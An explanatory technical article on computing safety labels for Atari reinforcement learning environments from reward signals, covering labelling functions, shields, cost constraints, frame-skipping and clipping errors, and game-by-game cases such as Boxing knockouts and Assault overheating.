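# Constructing safety labels for reinforcement learning environments from reward signals

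## Rewards, game scores and safety labels

Boxing is a video game that Activision published in 1980 for the Atari 2600 home console. The player controls one of two boxers, seen from above. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Boxing*, a long jab scores one point and a close punch scores two, and the other boxer loses the same number of points. Researchers use Boxing and dozens of other Atari games to train and test programs by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. In Boxing, the reward is positive when the program's boxer lands a punch and negative when the opponent does.

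The rewards are meant to teach the program to win. Safety researchers also want safety labels, which mark each moment of play as "safe" or "unsafe", so that they can count how often a program enters an unsafe situation or stop it before it does. Most environments provide rewards but no labels, and writing labels by hand takes a lot of work, so it is natural to try to compute them from the rewards.

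A fall in the Boxing score shows that the opponent has landed a punch, but the rules of the game do not determine whether that moment is unsafe, since taking punches is part of the sport. One person might call every punch a failure, and another only a knockout, which comes once the opponent has scored 100 hits. The current score is an even poorer guide, because it gives only the difference between the two players' points. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) reports that a beginner averaged −2 over five matches. A player can finish a match at −2 by losing 2–0 or 60–58.

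### Environments, runs and returns

The learning program is the agent, and the system it acts in is the environment. The usual mathematical model of an environment is a Markov decision process, which *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) writes as a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R). S is the set of possible states, s₀ is the starting state, and A is the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and it may vary by chance. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends on the current state and action but not on earlier events.

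A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. It can name one action for each state or give each action a probability. A run, often called a "trajectory" or "episode", is the complete sequence of states, actions and rewards produced when the agent follows its policy from the start of the game to the end. A history is the part of a run that has happened so far. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), a paper on agents that follow instructions in ordinary language, makes the same distinction between full trajectories and histories, but its histories list only states and actions. If a label depends on a score, the history must also include the rewards.

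Three quantities are easy to mix up here. The reward is the number the environment pays at one step. The score is the running total that a game displays. The return is the sum of rewards that the agent tries to make large, and it usually gives later rewards less weight. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time t as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the first reward after time t, R₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward, and as γ approaches 1 it cares about distant rewards almost as much as near ones.

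The discounted return can be positive even when the score falls. Suppose the agent's boxer lands a jab at the next step and takes a close punch three steps later, so that the rewards are +1, 0, 0 and −2. The score falls by one point. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 − 2 × 0.9³, or about −0.46, so the exchange was a bad one. With γ = 0.7, the return is 1 − 2 × 0.7³, or about +0.31, so the agent would do well to repeat it. The boxer takes the same punch in both cases, and a safety label should not depend on the discount factor. This is a good reason to compute labels from the individual rewards rather than from the discounted return.

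The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the runs that chance might produce. A policy that does extremely well in 99 runs and fails badly in one can still have a higher expected return than a policy that is good in all 100. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that the scores researchers use to rank training methods are also averages, whereas a safety-critical application needs a guarantee about the worst case.

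### Safety properties and labelling functions

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. If an agent violates it, the violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. For example, "the boxer is never knocked out" is a safety property, but "the boxer eventually lands a punch" is not, because the boxer could still land one as long as play can continue.

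The simplest safety properties are invariants. An invariant is a set of safe states that the agent must not leave. To state one, it is enough to say which states lie inside the set, and a labelling function does exactly this. For a safety property φ, Giacobbe and colleagues write the function as

L: S → {safe, unsafe}

with one such function for each property. A run satisfies φ if L returns "safe" for every state in it. A policy satisfies φ if no state that the agent can reach under that policy has the label "unsafe". One bad state in one possible run is therefore enough for a violation, however good the average.

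Some papers use a richer labelling function. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), the function lists the basic statements that are true in each state, such as "the gun has overheated" or "a life has just been lost". A logical formula over these statements then determines whether the state is safe. Each state still gets a yes or a no, but the researcher can combine a few basic statements into many different properties.

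A single picture of a boxing ring does not show how many punches have already landed, so a rule based only on this picture cannot distinguish a fresh boxer from one who is a punch away from being knocked out. Atari agents typically receive only the picture, so the games are best modelled as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. Giacobbe and colleagues recover an ordinary Markov decision process by treating the whole history of observations and actions as the state. Their labelling functions therefore take a history as input, which consists of the actions, video frames, life counts and rewards up to the present. A score-based label is the special case that uses only the rewards.

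People choose which states to call unsafe, since the mathematics doesn't determine this. Giacobbe and colleagues, who wrote 43 properties for Atari games, describe their own choice as "highly subjective". Some of the properties are far from the everyday meaning of "safety". Under one property for the game Bowling, for example, every state in which the player fails to score a strike is unsafe. Violating this property harms no one, but it is a legitimate invariant and a useful test of reliability.

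### Labels, penalties and cost signals

Reinforcement learning can incorporate safety without labels, and a negative number can serve several purposes. The property that the boxer is never knocked out is a requirement, and it exists whether or not anyone can measure it. A label is an attempt to track that property. If a programmer writes a rule that declares a knockout after 50 hits, that rule produces wrong labels but doesn't change the property.

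A penalty is a negative reward that a designer adds to discourage an event. It counts toward the return that the agent maximises, so other rewards can outweigh it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments for safe learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the pay is high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly, even after the fines.

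Suppose a careful car completes five trips an hour without a collision, and a reckless one completes ten and collides once. If each trip earns $10 and each collision brings a $40 fine, the careful car makes $50 an hour and the reckless car $60. The careful car would make more only if the fine were above $50. If the fare then rises to $20, the fine has to exceed $100 to have the same effect, even though collisions are just as dangerous as before. A safety label that marks every collision as unsafe would not change with the fare.

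Penalties can also favor inaction. In the games Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, Bellemare and colleagues got their best result from a policy that avoided losing points by taking no action, and none of their learning agents did better.

A cost signal is a second number that the environment returns alongside the reward. In OpenAI's environments, a robot has to move through a cluttered space, and running into the clutter incurs a cost without changing the task reward. The mathematical model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on motion planning for self-driving cars, gives the standard form, in which the agent looks for the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards while keeping the expected discounted sum of costs at or below a limit d.

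In the car example, OpenAI would have the designer choose an acceptable collision rate instead of guessing the right penalty. The training algorithm would then raise the penalty until the car stays within that limit.

Goodall and Belardinelli turn a label into a cost by setting the cost to 0 when the state is safe and to a positive constant C when it is not. A limit on expected cost is usually a weaker constraint than the invariant behind the label. Suppose that C is 1, that costs are not discounted, and that each run stops at its first unsafe state. The expected cost is then the probability that a run fails, and a limit of d = 0.1 allows one run in ten to fail. Only d = 0 restores the invariant, because costs are never negative and so their average can be zero only if the probability of reaching an unsafe state is zero.

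### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of the work on computing labels from game scores uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare and colleagues released in 2012. ALE is built on Stella, an Atari 2600 emulator, and presents each game to an agent as a reinforcement learning problem. It soon became a standard benchmark. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a neural network trained on ALE games in 2013 played Breakout, Enduro and Pong better than an expert human.

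The console has 128 bytes of working memory and a picture 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The joystick has nine positions, counting the centre, and one button, which makes 18 possible actions. ALE contains very little information about the games it runs. During play, it sends the agent's action to the emulator, then reads the screen and two fixed memory addresses, one for the score and one for the number of lives left. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next, though the exact definition differs between games. Users can also save the console's complete state and restore it later, so a program can try an action, observe the result and go back.

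The games are deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always give the same result. An agent could therefore succeed by memorising one long sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. To prevent this, the current version of ALE ignores the agent's choice with a probability of 25% and repeats the previous action, according to *Environments*, the Farama Foundation's official documentation for the software. One good run is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the next may go differently.

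In principle, the memory would be the best source of labels because its 128 bytes, together with a few registers and timers, make up the full state of the game, including anything not shown on screen. Giacobbe and colleagues considered using it but gave up the idea because even simple properties proved hard to define correctly in terms of memory. Each game uses the bytes differently, and ALE has no list of which byte holds the temperature of a gun or the position of a ball.

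An earlier result supports the same conclusion. Bellemare and colleagues gave some of their learning agents the contents of memory and others features of the screen image, and were surprised that the memory-based agents did not do better overall. They concluded that the image contains structure that is hard to extract from the memory bits. Boxing was an exception, where the memory-based agent averaged 44 and the best image-based agent averaged 16. But even when an agent learns to use raw memory well, its success does not show what the bytes mean, which a person writing a labelling function has to know.

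Giacobbe and colleagues therefore used the outputs ALE already provides. Some of their labelling functions mark a state as unsafe when the life counter drops. Others use the score, such as the one for Boxing, which adds up the negative rewards and registers a knockout when the total reaches −100. The rest check the colours of particular pixels or track objects across the screen. Giacobbe and colleagues call the score method "reward-based labelling", and it produces the score-based labels defined above.

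### What the labels are for

The most direct use of the labels is to check a trained agent. The researcher lets the agent play from a range of starting positions, applies the labelling function to every state it visits, and records whether any are labelled unsafe. The agent never sees the labels, so they don't affect how it plays.

A shield sits between the agent and the game and overrides actions that would lead to an unsafe state. The shield that Giacobbe and colleagues built simulates the game a few steps ahead, labels the simulated states, and forbids any action that has no safe continuation within those steps. If every action is forbidden, the shield does not override the agent's choice. Because a shield needs labels for states that have not happened yet, the labelling function must work inside a simulation as well as on a recording.

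Goodall and Belardinelli converted the same Atari labels into costs and used them during training. Their agent learns a model of the game that predicts costs along with rewards. It also learns a second policy, trained only to keep costs low, which takes over when the model predicts a violation.

The effect of a labelling mistake depends on how the labels are used. When they are used only to check an agent's behaviour, a missed violation makes the report wrong but doesn't change what the agent does. When a shield uses them to block unsafe moves, it can let a violation through or block a harmless move. An agent trained on wrong labels may learn to avoid safe situations or to seek out dangerous ones that the labels miss.

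## How a safety label is computed from a score

A score-based label is computed with a short formula over the rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₜ received up to the current step t. Giacobbe and colleagues give one such formula, for a knockout in Boxing, and add that many other properties follow from the reward "through various schemes similar to Boxing". Their GitHub repository, *bounded-prescience*, lists each property with a short description, such as "Opponent scores" for Ice Hockey. Apart from the knockout rule, the formulas below are reconstructions from those descriptions, and the code may compute the labels differently.

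### Single losses and accumulated losses

The simplest rule looks only at the latest reward:

unsafe at step t if rₜ < 0

This single-loss rule suits Ice Hockey, where the score is the difference between the two teams' goals. A goal for the opponent gives a reward of −1, and the rule marks that step as unsafe.

A knockout in Boxing is the result of many punches, so its rule has to add up the losses:

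Nₜ = max(0, −r₁) + max(0, −r₂) + … + max(0, −rₜ)

unsafe at step t if Nₜ ≥ 100

The term max(0, −r) is the size of the loss when r is negative and zero otherwise. N therefore counts the points the opponent has won, and the agent cannot reduce it. Giacobbe and colleagues describe a knockout as 100 hits, but the Farama Foundation describes it as 100 points. A close punch is worth two points, so 50 punches can be enough for a knockout. The formula uses points, so the imprecise wording doesn't affect it.

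Atari scores are whole numbers, so N reaches 1 at the first negative reward. A recorded run therefore breaks the single-loss rule exactly when it breaks an accumulated-loss rule with a threshold of 1, and either rule can be used to check it.

The two rules affect a shield differently. Once N reaches its threshold, it stays there, so a rule based on N would label every state unsafe after the agent concedes its first goal in Ice Hockey. The shield would then find no safe action and would not change the agent's actions for the rest of the match. The single-loss rule labels only the step in which the agent concedes a goal, so the shield can keep trying to prevent the next one.

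### Why the net score cannot show a knockout

Suppose that the agent wins 60 points in a match and loses 100. The table follows the match to its end.

| Moment | Agent's points | Opponent's points | Net score | N | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through | 35 | 52 | −17 | 52 | safe |
| Before the last jab | 60 | 99 | −39 | 99 | safe |
| After the last jab | 60 | 100 | −40 | 100 | unsafe |

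A rule that detects a knockout when the net score reaches −100 would miss this knockout, because the rule works only if the agent has not scored. Changing the threshold to −40 doesn't help, because an agent losing 40–0 also has a net score of −40 but has not been knocked out.

No other threshold works either. The agent may have anything from 0 to 99 points when the opponent reaches 100, so a knockout can happen at any net score from −100 to −1. An agent that has not been knocked out can have any of those scores except −100.

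### Final results and missing gains

For other properties the net score is the right quantity. The repository lists "Losing the match" as a violation in Boxing and "Not winning over the opponent" as a violation in Fishing Derby, a game in which two anglers compete for fish. Both depend on who is ahead at the end:

unsafe at step t if the match ends at t and r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ < 0 (Boxing)

unsafe at step t if the match ends at t and r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ ≤ 0 (Fishing Derby)

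The two versions of this final-result rule differ only in how they treat a draw, which is neither a win nor a loss.

The remaining properties concern a reward that never comes. In Bowling, the repository's property `no-hit` is violated by "Missing all pins", and in Boxing the property `no-enemy-ko` is violated when the match ends without a knockout of the opponent. A missing-gain rule needs an attempt with a beginning and an end, and a number g for the points that a success would bring:

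W = the sum of max(0, r) over the steps of the attempt

unsafe at step t if the attempt ends at t and W < g

For `no-hit`, the attempt is a throw and g is 1, since one fallen pin is enough. For `no-enemy-ko`, the attempt is the whole match and g is 100.

The rewards alone do not show when a throw in Bowling has ended, because most steps bring a reward of zero, including all the steps in which the ball is still rolling. According to the Farama Foundation, the game also stays frozen, with no reward and no end to the episode, until the player presses the fire button. A labelling function therefore needs another signal, such as the ball's position on the screen or a fixed number of frames after the throw. Giacobbe and colleagues may well have used the screen for Bowling, since their conference poster describes the labelling as "handcrafted from graphical output".

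The label also depends on what counts as an attempt. A bowler normally has two throws at each set of ten pins. If the first throw knocks down nine and the second misses the last one, the second throw scores no points. This is a violation if each throw counts as an attempt, but not if the two throws together count as one. Under either definition, an agent that never presses the fire button never violates the property, because no attempt ever ends.

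The end of a match is easier to detect because ALE reports it, but the same signal can have other causes. *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018) explains that ALE also ends an episode when it reaches a frame limit set by the user. An agent that is two goals behind at that point has not yet lost the match.

Some software also ends the episode at every lost life. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, found that this option is on by default in the libraries CleanRL and StableBaselines3 and off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium. When it is on, a program that resets its totals at the end of each episode would reset them after every lost life.

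### Three Boxing properties and a confusing name

The repository defines three properties specific to Boxing: `knock-out` (getting knocked out), `lose` (losing the match) and `no-enemy-ko`. Each name describes what violates the property. The following table applies the formulas above to four possible results.

| Final points, agent–opponent | `knock-out` | `lose` | `no-enemy-ko` |
|---|---|---|---|
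| 100–60 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| 60–40 | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| 40–60 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| 60–100 | violated | violated | violated |

The properties can be ordered so that each one implies the next. For example, an agent that knocks out its opponent has won the match, and an agent that has not lost the match cannot have been knocked out.

The paper's text gives one of the properties the wrong name. It uses `no-enemy-ko` for "not to get knocked out", but in the repository that name refers to the much harder requirement that the agent knock out its opponent. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the poster lists all three names separately. It matters to anyone who looks up results by name, because an agent that wins every match 60–40 always satisfies the first property and violates the second.

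### Carrying the count from step to step

The latest reward, like a single image of the ring, does not show how close a knockout is. A jab from the opponent gives a reward of −1 whether N was 30 or 99 beforehand, but it knocks the agent out only if N was 99.

Atari agents usually receive the last four frames together. Bista explains that this lets the agent work out which way a ball is moving, which a single frame cannot show. Four frames are far too few to add up the punches in a two-minute match. A program could read the points from the digits the game displays above the ring, but that would make the label pixel-based.

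The history that Giacobbe and colleagues use as the state does include every punch. Castro calls the full sequence "purely a theoretical construct" when it serves as the input to an agent, because nobody trains agents that way. A labelling function doesn't need all of it either. For the knockout rule it is enough to add the counter to the state:

new state = (s, n), where n is a whole number from 0 to 100

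After a step with reward r, the counter n becomes min(100, n + max(0, −r)). The label is "unsafe" if n = 100 and "safe" otherwise. The next pair of state and counter now depends only on the current pair and the action, as a Markov decision process requires, and the label is again a function of the current state. Adding the counter multiplies the number of states by up to 101.

The same fix works for the other rules. The single-loss rule needs the latest reward, and the final-result rule needs the running score and a flag for the end of the match. The missing-gain rule needs the points won since the attempt began and a flag for the end of the attempt.

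Boxing keeps the opponent's points in the console's memory, since it has to stop the match at 100 points. The counter rebuilds this number because ALE does not pass it on. *JAXtari* (2026) is a set of Atari games that researchers rewrote by hand for fast simulation. Each game's state exposes quantities such as player positions and scores, so a labelling function for these versions could read the opponent's points directly. However, its labels would apply to the rewritten game, whose scoring rules might differ from the original's by mistake.

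If the counter N is kept outside the emulator, the program also has to restore it after each of the shield's simulations, because the saved state that the shield restores does not include it. Suppose the shield simulates three possible futures and the opponent lands a jab in each. Unless the program restores N, it rises by three even though no jab has landed in the real game. The shield would soon intervene to prevent a knockout that was still far off.

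The count must also begin at the start of the match. In one common test procedure, ALE plays a recorded human opening before it hands control to the agent, and points lost in that opening count toward the knockout.

### How frame skipping hides losses

Software for training Atari agents usually repeats each action for four frames and returns a single reward for all of them. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes how the software adds up the rewards from the skipped frames "so they are not lost". In its experiments with multi-agent games, frame skipping improved performance significantly.

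Adding up the rewards in a step preserves the total but can hide losses. If the opponent lands a jab and the agent answers with a jab within the same four frames, the reward is −1 + 1 = 0, and N does not change. In general, when the agent gains a points and loses b points in one step, N rises by max(0, b − a) instead of b, so it undercounts the loss by the smaller of a and b.

One such exchange is enough to make the knockout rule fail. The match stops when the opponent reaches 100 points, so if N is one point too low, N ends at 99 and the label never changes to "unsafe".

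The risk grows with the number of frames in a step. Version 5 of the Atari environments in Gymnasium, a widely used library, already skips frames in groups of four, and many researchers add other software that does the same. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports an effective skip of 16 frames for this reason, about a quarter of a second of play. The paper discloses this setting, but a researcher could easily end up with it by accident.

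Researchers can fix this by switching off the built-in frame skipping, repeating each action in their own code, and adding up the losses frame by frame before combining the rewards. The agent can still act once every four frames. However, this method cannot separate two punches that land in the same frame, because ALE computes one reward from the difference between the boxers' points.

The problem also occurs outside Atari, in Stable-Retro, a toolkit for turning other console games into learning environments. A designer lists the game variables that should count toward the reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Game Integration* page, the software weights each variable as a reward or a penalty and adds the results into one number per step. A labelling function can recover the penalties from the variables, but not from this number alone.

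### How clipping shrinks losses

The size of rewards varies widely between games, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that the same learning settings would work for seven games. This method, called reward clipping, became standard. Castro points out that it leaves the agent unable to distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

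In Boxing, clipping reduces a close punch from two points to one. If the opponent reaches 100 points with 30 close punches and 40 jabs, the clipped count at the knockout is 70. This count can be anywhere from 50 to 100, depending on the mix of punches, so lowering the threshold would not fix the rule. With a threshold of 50, an agent that had taken 50 jabs would be labelled as knocked out when the opponent had only 50 of the 100 points needed.

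The final-result rule can mislabel both wins and losses when rewards are clipped. An agent that lands 10 close punches and takes 15 jabs wins 20–15, but its clipped rewards add up to 10 − 15 = −5, so the rule labels the match a loss. If the boxers swap roles, the agent loses 15–20, but the rule labels the match a win.

The two faults usually occur together. *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (2016), which studies Atari games, adds up the original rewards over four frames and clips the sum. Each step can then add at most 1 to N, however many punches the opponent lands during those frames. The following table shows the effect of each fault on its own.

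| Rule | Frame skipping | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Single loss (Ice Hockey) | can hide a loss behind a gain | no effect, since the sign survives |
| Accumulated losses (Boxing, `knock-out`) | can make N too low | can make N too low |
| Final result (Boxing, `lose`) | no effect on the total | can reverse the result |
| Missing gain (Bowling, `no-hit`) | no effect, since Bowling has no losses | no effect, since any gain stays positive |
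| Missing gain (Boxing, `no-enemy-ko`) | can make W too low | can make W too low |

The labelling function uses the same arithmetic for both knockout properties. It misses a knockout of the agent if N is too low, and if W is too low, it reports a violation even though the agent has knocked out its opponent.

Clipping is easier to avoid than frame skipping because the original rewards usually still exist somewhere in the program. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes Atari experiments in which the environment returns unclipped rewards and the program stores only their signs as training data. A labelling function would need to run during play to get the correct rewards. It would get only the signs if it ran later on the stored data, which is the more tempting option for anyone who wants to label old recordings.

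### The last step of the match

When the knockout punch ends the match, ALE sends the last reward and the end-of-episode signal in the same message. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* state that ALE then emulates nothing further until a reset, so there is no later frame of the agent lying on the canvas for a labelling function to mark.

In the formal model of Giacobbe and colleagues, every finished run moves into a single terminating state, which always has the label "safe". Because all runs share this state, labelling it "unsafe" would make every finished match count as a violation. The label for a knockout therefore has to go on the preceding state, whose history already includes the final reward.

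Whether a program checks the final total depends on where the safety check is placed in the loop. The sample agent that Machado and colleagues provide repeats a loop until the game is over, each time taking an action, receiving the reward and adding it to the total. A safety check placed directly after the addition catches the knockout. If the check is instead at the top of the loop, before the action, it never runs on the final total because the loop has already stopped. The final-result rule would then never report a violation, since it can do so only on the last step.

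With a shield, the mistake would affect the agent's actions as well as the reported results. The shield accepts a simulated future that reaches the end of the game if no state along the way is labeled "unsafe". If the check misses the last reward, the shield treats a knockout two steps ahead as a harmless end to the match and allows the actions that lead to it.

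## When the score identifies the unsafe event

The knockout rule for Boxing works because the agent loses points only when the opponent lands a punch. In other games, the score identifies unsafe events less reliably. In the shooting game Assault, for example, the score is the same whether the player's cannon overheats or an enemy missile destroys it, so no formula over the rewards can distinguish the two events.

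Giacobbe and colleagues decided game by game whether the score was enough to identify the unsafe event, and they give no general test. Such a test takes only a few lines to derive from the definitions.

### The recoverability criterion

Write r(h) for the sequence of rewards in a history h, and L(h) for the correct label of that history. A safety property is recoverable from the score if there is a function f that takes only a reward sequence as its input and satisfies

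f(r(h)) = L(h) for every possible history h

A history is possible if some sequence of actions, together with chance, can produce it. The criterion is then:

*A safety property is recoverable from the score if and only if no two possible histories have the same reward sequence but different labels.*

To prove the first direction, suppose that two possible histories have the same reward sequence, but one is safe and the other unsafe. The function f receives the same input for both, so it returns the same label, which is wrong for one of them. One such pair is therefore enough to rule out every score-based label.

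Conversely, if no such pair exists, all histories with the same reward sequence have the same label. We can then define f to map each possible reward sequence to the label its histories share, so f always gives the correct label.

This table would be too large to build. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.atari.boxing.boxing*, which documents a two-player version of Boxing, a match lasts about 1,200 steps. If each step can bring a reward of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, there are up to 5¹²⁰⁰ reward sequences, a number with 839 digits. The proof shows only that a correct rule exists. Finding a short one, such as the counter N from the previous section, takes knowledge of the game.

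One pair of histories is enough to refute recoverability, but recordings without such a pair can't confirm it, however many there are, because the next recording might supply one. Confirming it requires reasoning from the rules of the game.

Whether the score identifies the unsafe event also depends on which histories are possible. In Boxing, the net score is enough to identify an agent's knockout if the agent never punches, but not if it does. A label may therefore show no errors when tested on recordings of one agent and still be wrong for the next.

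A property that is recoverable from the rewards remains recoverable when the life counter is added, since f can ignore the counter. Discarding information can make the property unrecoverable, so a rule that is exact for the original rewards may fail after frame skipping or clipping.

### False alarms and misses

In practice, a labelling function looks for some pattern in the rewards, such as losses that add up to 100. The label is exact if the pattern meets two conditions:

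- **No false alarms:** the pattern appears only when the unsafe event has happened.
- **No misses:** whenever the unsafe event has happened, the pattern appears.

A property is recoverable exactly when some pattern flags every unsafe event and raises no false alarms. A function can meet the first condition by always returning "unsafe" and the second by always returning "safe", so neither condition is useful alone.

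Giacobbe and colleagues justify their knockout rule by noting that in Boxing "there is no other way of losing score". This rules out false alarms, since 100 lost points can then only mean 100 points for the opponent. Ruling out misses also requires that every point the opponent wins lowers the agent's score by one. This is true in Boxing, so the game meets both conditions, except perhaps when both boxers land a punch in the same frame.

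A different rule avoids even this exception. A match lasts two minutes unless a knockout ends it sooner, so an agent that is behind when a match ends early must have been knocked out. The only score this rule uses is the final total, which is correct even when individual losses are hidden. However, the rule also requires the time the match ended, and it would falsely report a knockout if a frame limit set by the user cut the match short while the agent was behind.

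A rule that meets only one of the conditions can still be useful. For example, labeling a knockout in Boxing only when the net score reaches −100 produces misses but no false alarms, so the count is a lower bound on the number of knockouts. A rule with false alarms but no misses gives an upper bound, so a count of zero means there were no violations.

### Overheating in Assault

In *Assault*, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and fires at aliens released by a mothership. The manual for Bomb's *Assault* lists two ways to lose a cannon, colliding with an enemy weapon and overheating from too much firing. A bar at the bottom of the screen shows the cannon's temperature, which falls when the player stops unnecessary firing.

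Giacobbe and colleagues wanted a label for overheating alone, because it is much easier to avoid than death in general. The agent can prevent it by not firing, even in the last frame before the cannon overheats. But they found that overheating brings the "exact same punishment as dying" in any other way. The following table shows two runs that start from the same position and differ only in the cause of death, where p is the number of points for destroying an alien.

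| Moment | Reward in both runs | Lives in both runs | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +p | 3 | destroys an alien | destroys an alien |
| Next few seconds | 0 | 3 | keeps firing and misses | stops firing |
| End | 0 | 2 | cannon overheats | missile hits cannon |
| Correct label for `overheat` | | | unsafe | safe |

The two runs have the same rewards but different labels, so `overheat` can't be recovered from the score. Adding the life counter doesn't help, because it is also the same in both.

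The argument requires the two deaths to fall on the same frame. The table is a constructed example, not an emulator recording, but the rules make such a pair very likely. Missed shots earn nothing, so an agent can make the overheating happen earlier or later without changing its rewards. The property would be recoverable only if the timing of an overheating could never match that of a missile hit. Even without an exact match, a working label would be hard to construct, because a lost life doesn't show which of the two caused it.

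The agent's actions contain more information than its rewards do. A program could estimate the cannon's temperature by counting recent shots, but it would need the exact heating and cooling rates, and a missile can also hit a cannon that is already hot. Giacobbe and colleagues read the temperature bar from the screen instead.

A researcher could avoid reading the screen by using the loss of any life as a substitute label. This label catches every overheating, because the agent loses a life each time its cannon overheats, but it also gives a false alarm each time the agent loses a life to a missile. Three lost lives could therefore mean anywhere from zero to three overheatings, though zero lost lives means there were none.

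The substitute is exact for a broader property. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Assault with the safety formula

¬hit ∧ ¬overheat

which means "not hit and not overheated". If the two causes in the manual are the only ones, this formula is violated exactly when the agent loses a life, and the life counter is all the labelling function needs. A broad property can thus be recoverable even though a narrower one inside it is not. The price is that the label no longer separates a mistake that any agent should avoid from one that may take real skill to avoid.

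### Three groups of Atari properties

Sorting the rest of the library requires knowing how each game awards points. The Farama Foundation's pages for *Frostbite* and other games refer readers to each game's manual for the exact rewards. A manual is good evidence but not conclusive, because ALE sometimes uses a different score. For example, the manual for the racing game *Enduro* (Activision, 1983) measures success in days and miles, while ALE rewards the agent for each car it passes.

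Losing a life is by far the most common property. It appears for 18 games in the repository's list, which covers only part of the library and stops at the game Jamesbond. ALE's life counter supplies this label directly, whether or not the score changes. The list and the conference poster together name another 18 properties, 14 of which fit into three groups.

| Relation to the score | Properties |
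|---|---|
| The score records the event | Boxing `knock-out`, `lose` and `no-enemy-ko`; Ice Hockey `enemy-score`; Fishing Derby `lose`; Bowling `no-hit` and `no-strike` |
| The score merges the event with others | Assault `overheat`; Frostbite `freezing`; Gravitar `fuel` |
| The score may not record the event at all | Freeway `hit`; Enduro `crash-car`; Double Dunk `out-of-bounds` and `shoot-bf-clear` |

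All seven of these properties come from sports games, and each is about points, goals or pins, so the score identifies them. The Bowling labels also need a signal for the end of a throw.

Labelling `no-strike` needs extra care because, under the usual rules of ten-pin bowling, a strike earns bonus points that depend on the next two throws. If the game adds these points later, a throw that raises the score by ten may not be a strike. A labelling function would have to work out which points belong to which throw.

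In Frostbite, the player builds igloos by jumping across floating ice. According to the game's manual, which Every Game Going reproduces, the player dies if crabs, geese or clams push him into the sea, if a bear chases him off the screen, or if the temperature reaches zero before he has entered his igloo. The scoring table contains only gains, such as 10 points for each block of ice and 160 for entering the igloo on the first level.

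The score alone cannot identify freezing. Suppose one player stands on the shore until he freezes, while another falls into the water halfway through that time and is on his next life when the first freezes. Neither has earned a point, so their reward sequences are identical.

A program could detect freezing much better if it used the life counter and a clock. The player always starts at 45 degrees and the temperature falls steadily. If it falls at the same rate on every level, freezing always takes the same amount of time. The program could then ignore any life lost sooner and label a life lost at exactly that moment as freezing. That label would almost certainly be right, because a false alarm would require a different kind of death on the same frame. This would not work in Assault, because the time to overheating depends on how often the agent fires.

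Gravitar is a space game in which the ship uses fuel for its engines, shields and tractor beam. The player starts with 10,000 units, and according to Arcade History's *Gravitar [Model CX2685]*, the game ends when the fuel runs out or the last ship is gone. If an agent runs out of fuel on its last ship, the score and the life counter look the same as if an enemy had shot the ship down. If the game ends while the agent still has spare ships, it must have run out of fuel, and the life counter would show the spare ships unless ALE sets it to zero at the end of every game.

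An unsafe event may leave the score unchanged. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and earns one point for each crossing, according to Activision's *Freeway Instructions*. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back one lane or to the curb, depending on the difficulty setting, but the player loses no points.

A chicken that never leaves the curb and one that cars keep knocking back both receive zero reward at every step. Only the second has violated `hit`, so the violation can't be identified from the score. A long gap between two crossings doesn't prove a hit either. A hit delays the chicken, but so does careful play, and the manual recommends sometimes "sitting back and waiting for just the right opening". Timing can only rule out a hit when a crossing is too fast to have included one.

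A crash in Enduro also loses the player time. The Activision manual requires the player to pass 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each later day, and lists no penalty for hitting one. In ALE, the agent gains a point for each car it passes and loses one for each car that passes it, though its total cannot fall below zero. A crash slows the agent down, so other cars may overtake it and the reward may turn negative.

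A rule that treated every negative reward in Enduro as a crash would produce false alarms and miss some crashes. The game's designer, Larry Miller, advises players to slow down behind a group of cars that blocks the road, and to steer into the roadside rather than hit another car. Either move can let other cars pass, which can produce a negative reward without a crash. The rule would miss a crash if an agent that had not yet passed any cars hit the first car ahead and stayed behind it. The agent's total is already zero and cannot fall, so its rewards are the same as if it had braked in time.

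Double Dunk is a basketball game with two players on each team. Giacobbe and colleagues write that the game penalises a player who steps out of bounds, but they don't specify the penalty. The repository describes the other violation, `shoot-bf-clear`, as losing the ball by shooting before "clearing" it, which in half-court basketball means taking it back out past a line. If the penalty for both violations is only the loss of the ball, the score changes later or not at all. Points scored by the opponent after the turnover would not identify a violation, because the opponent can also score after an ordinary steal.

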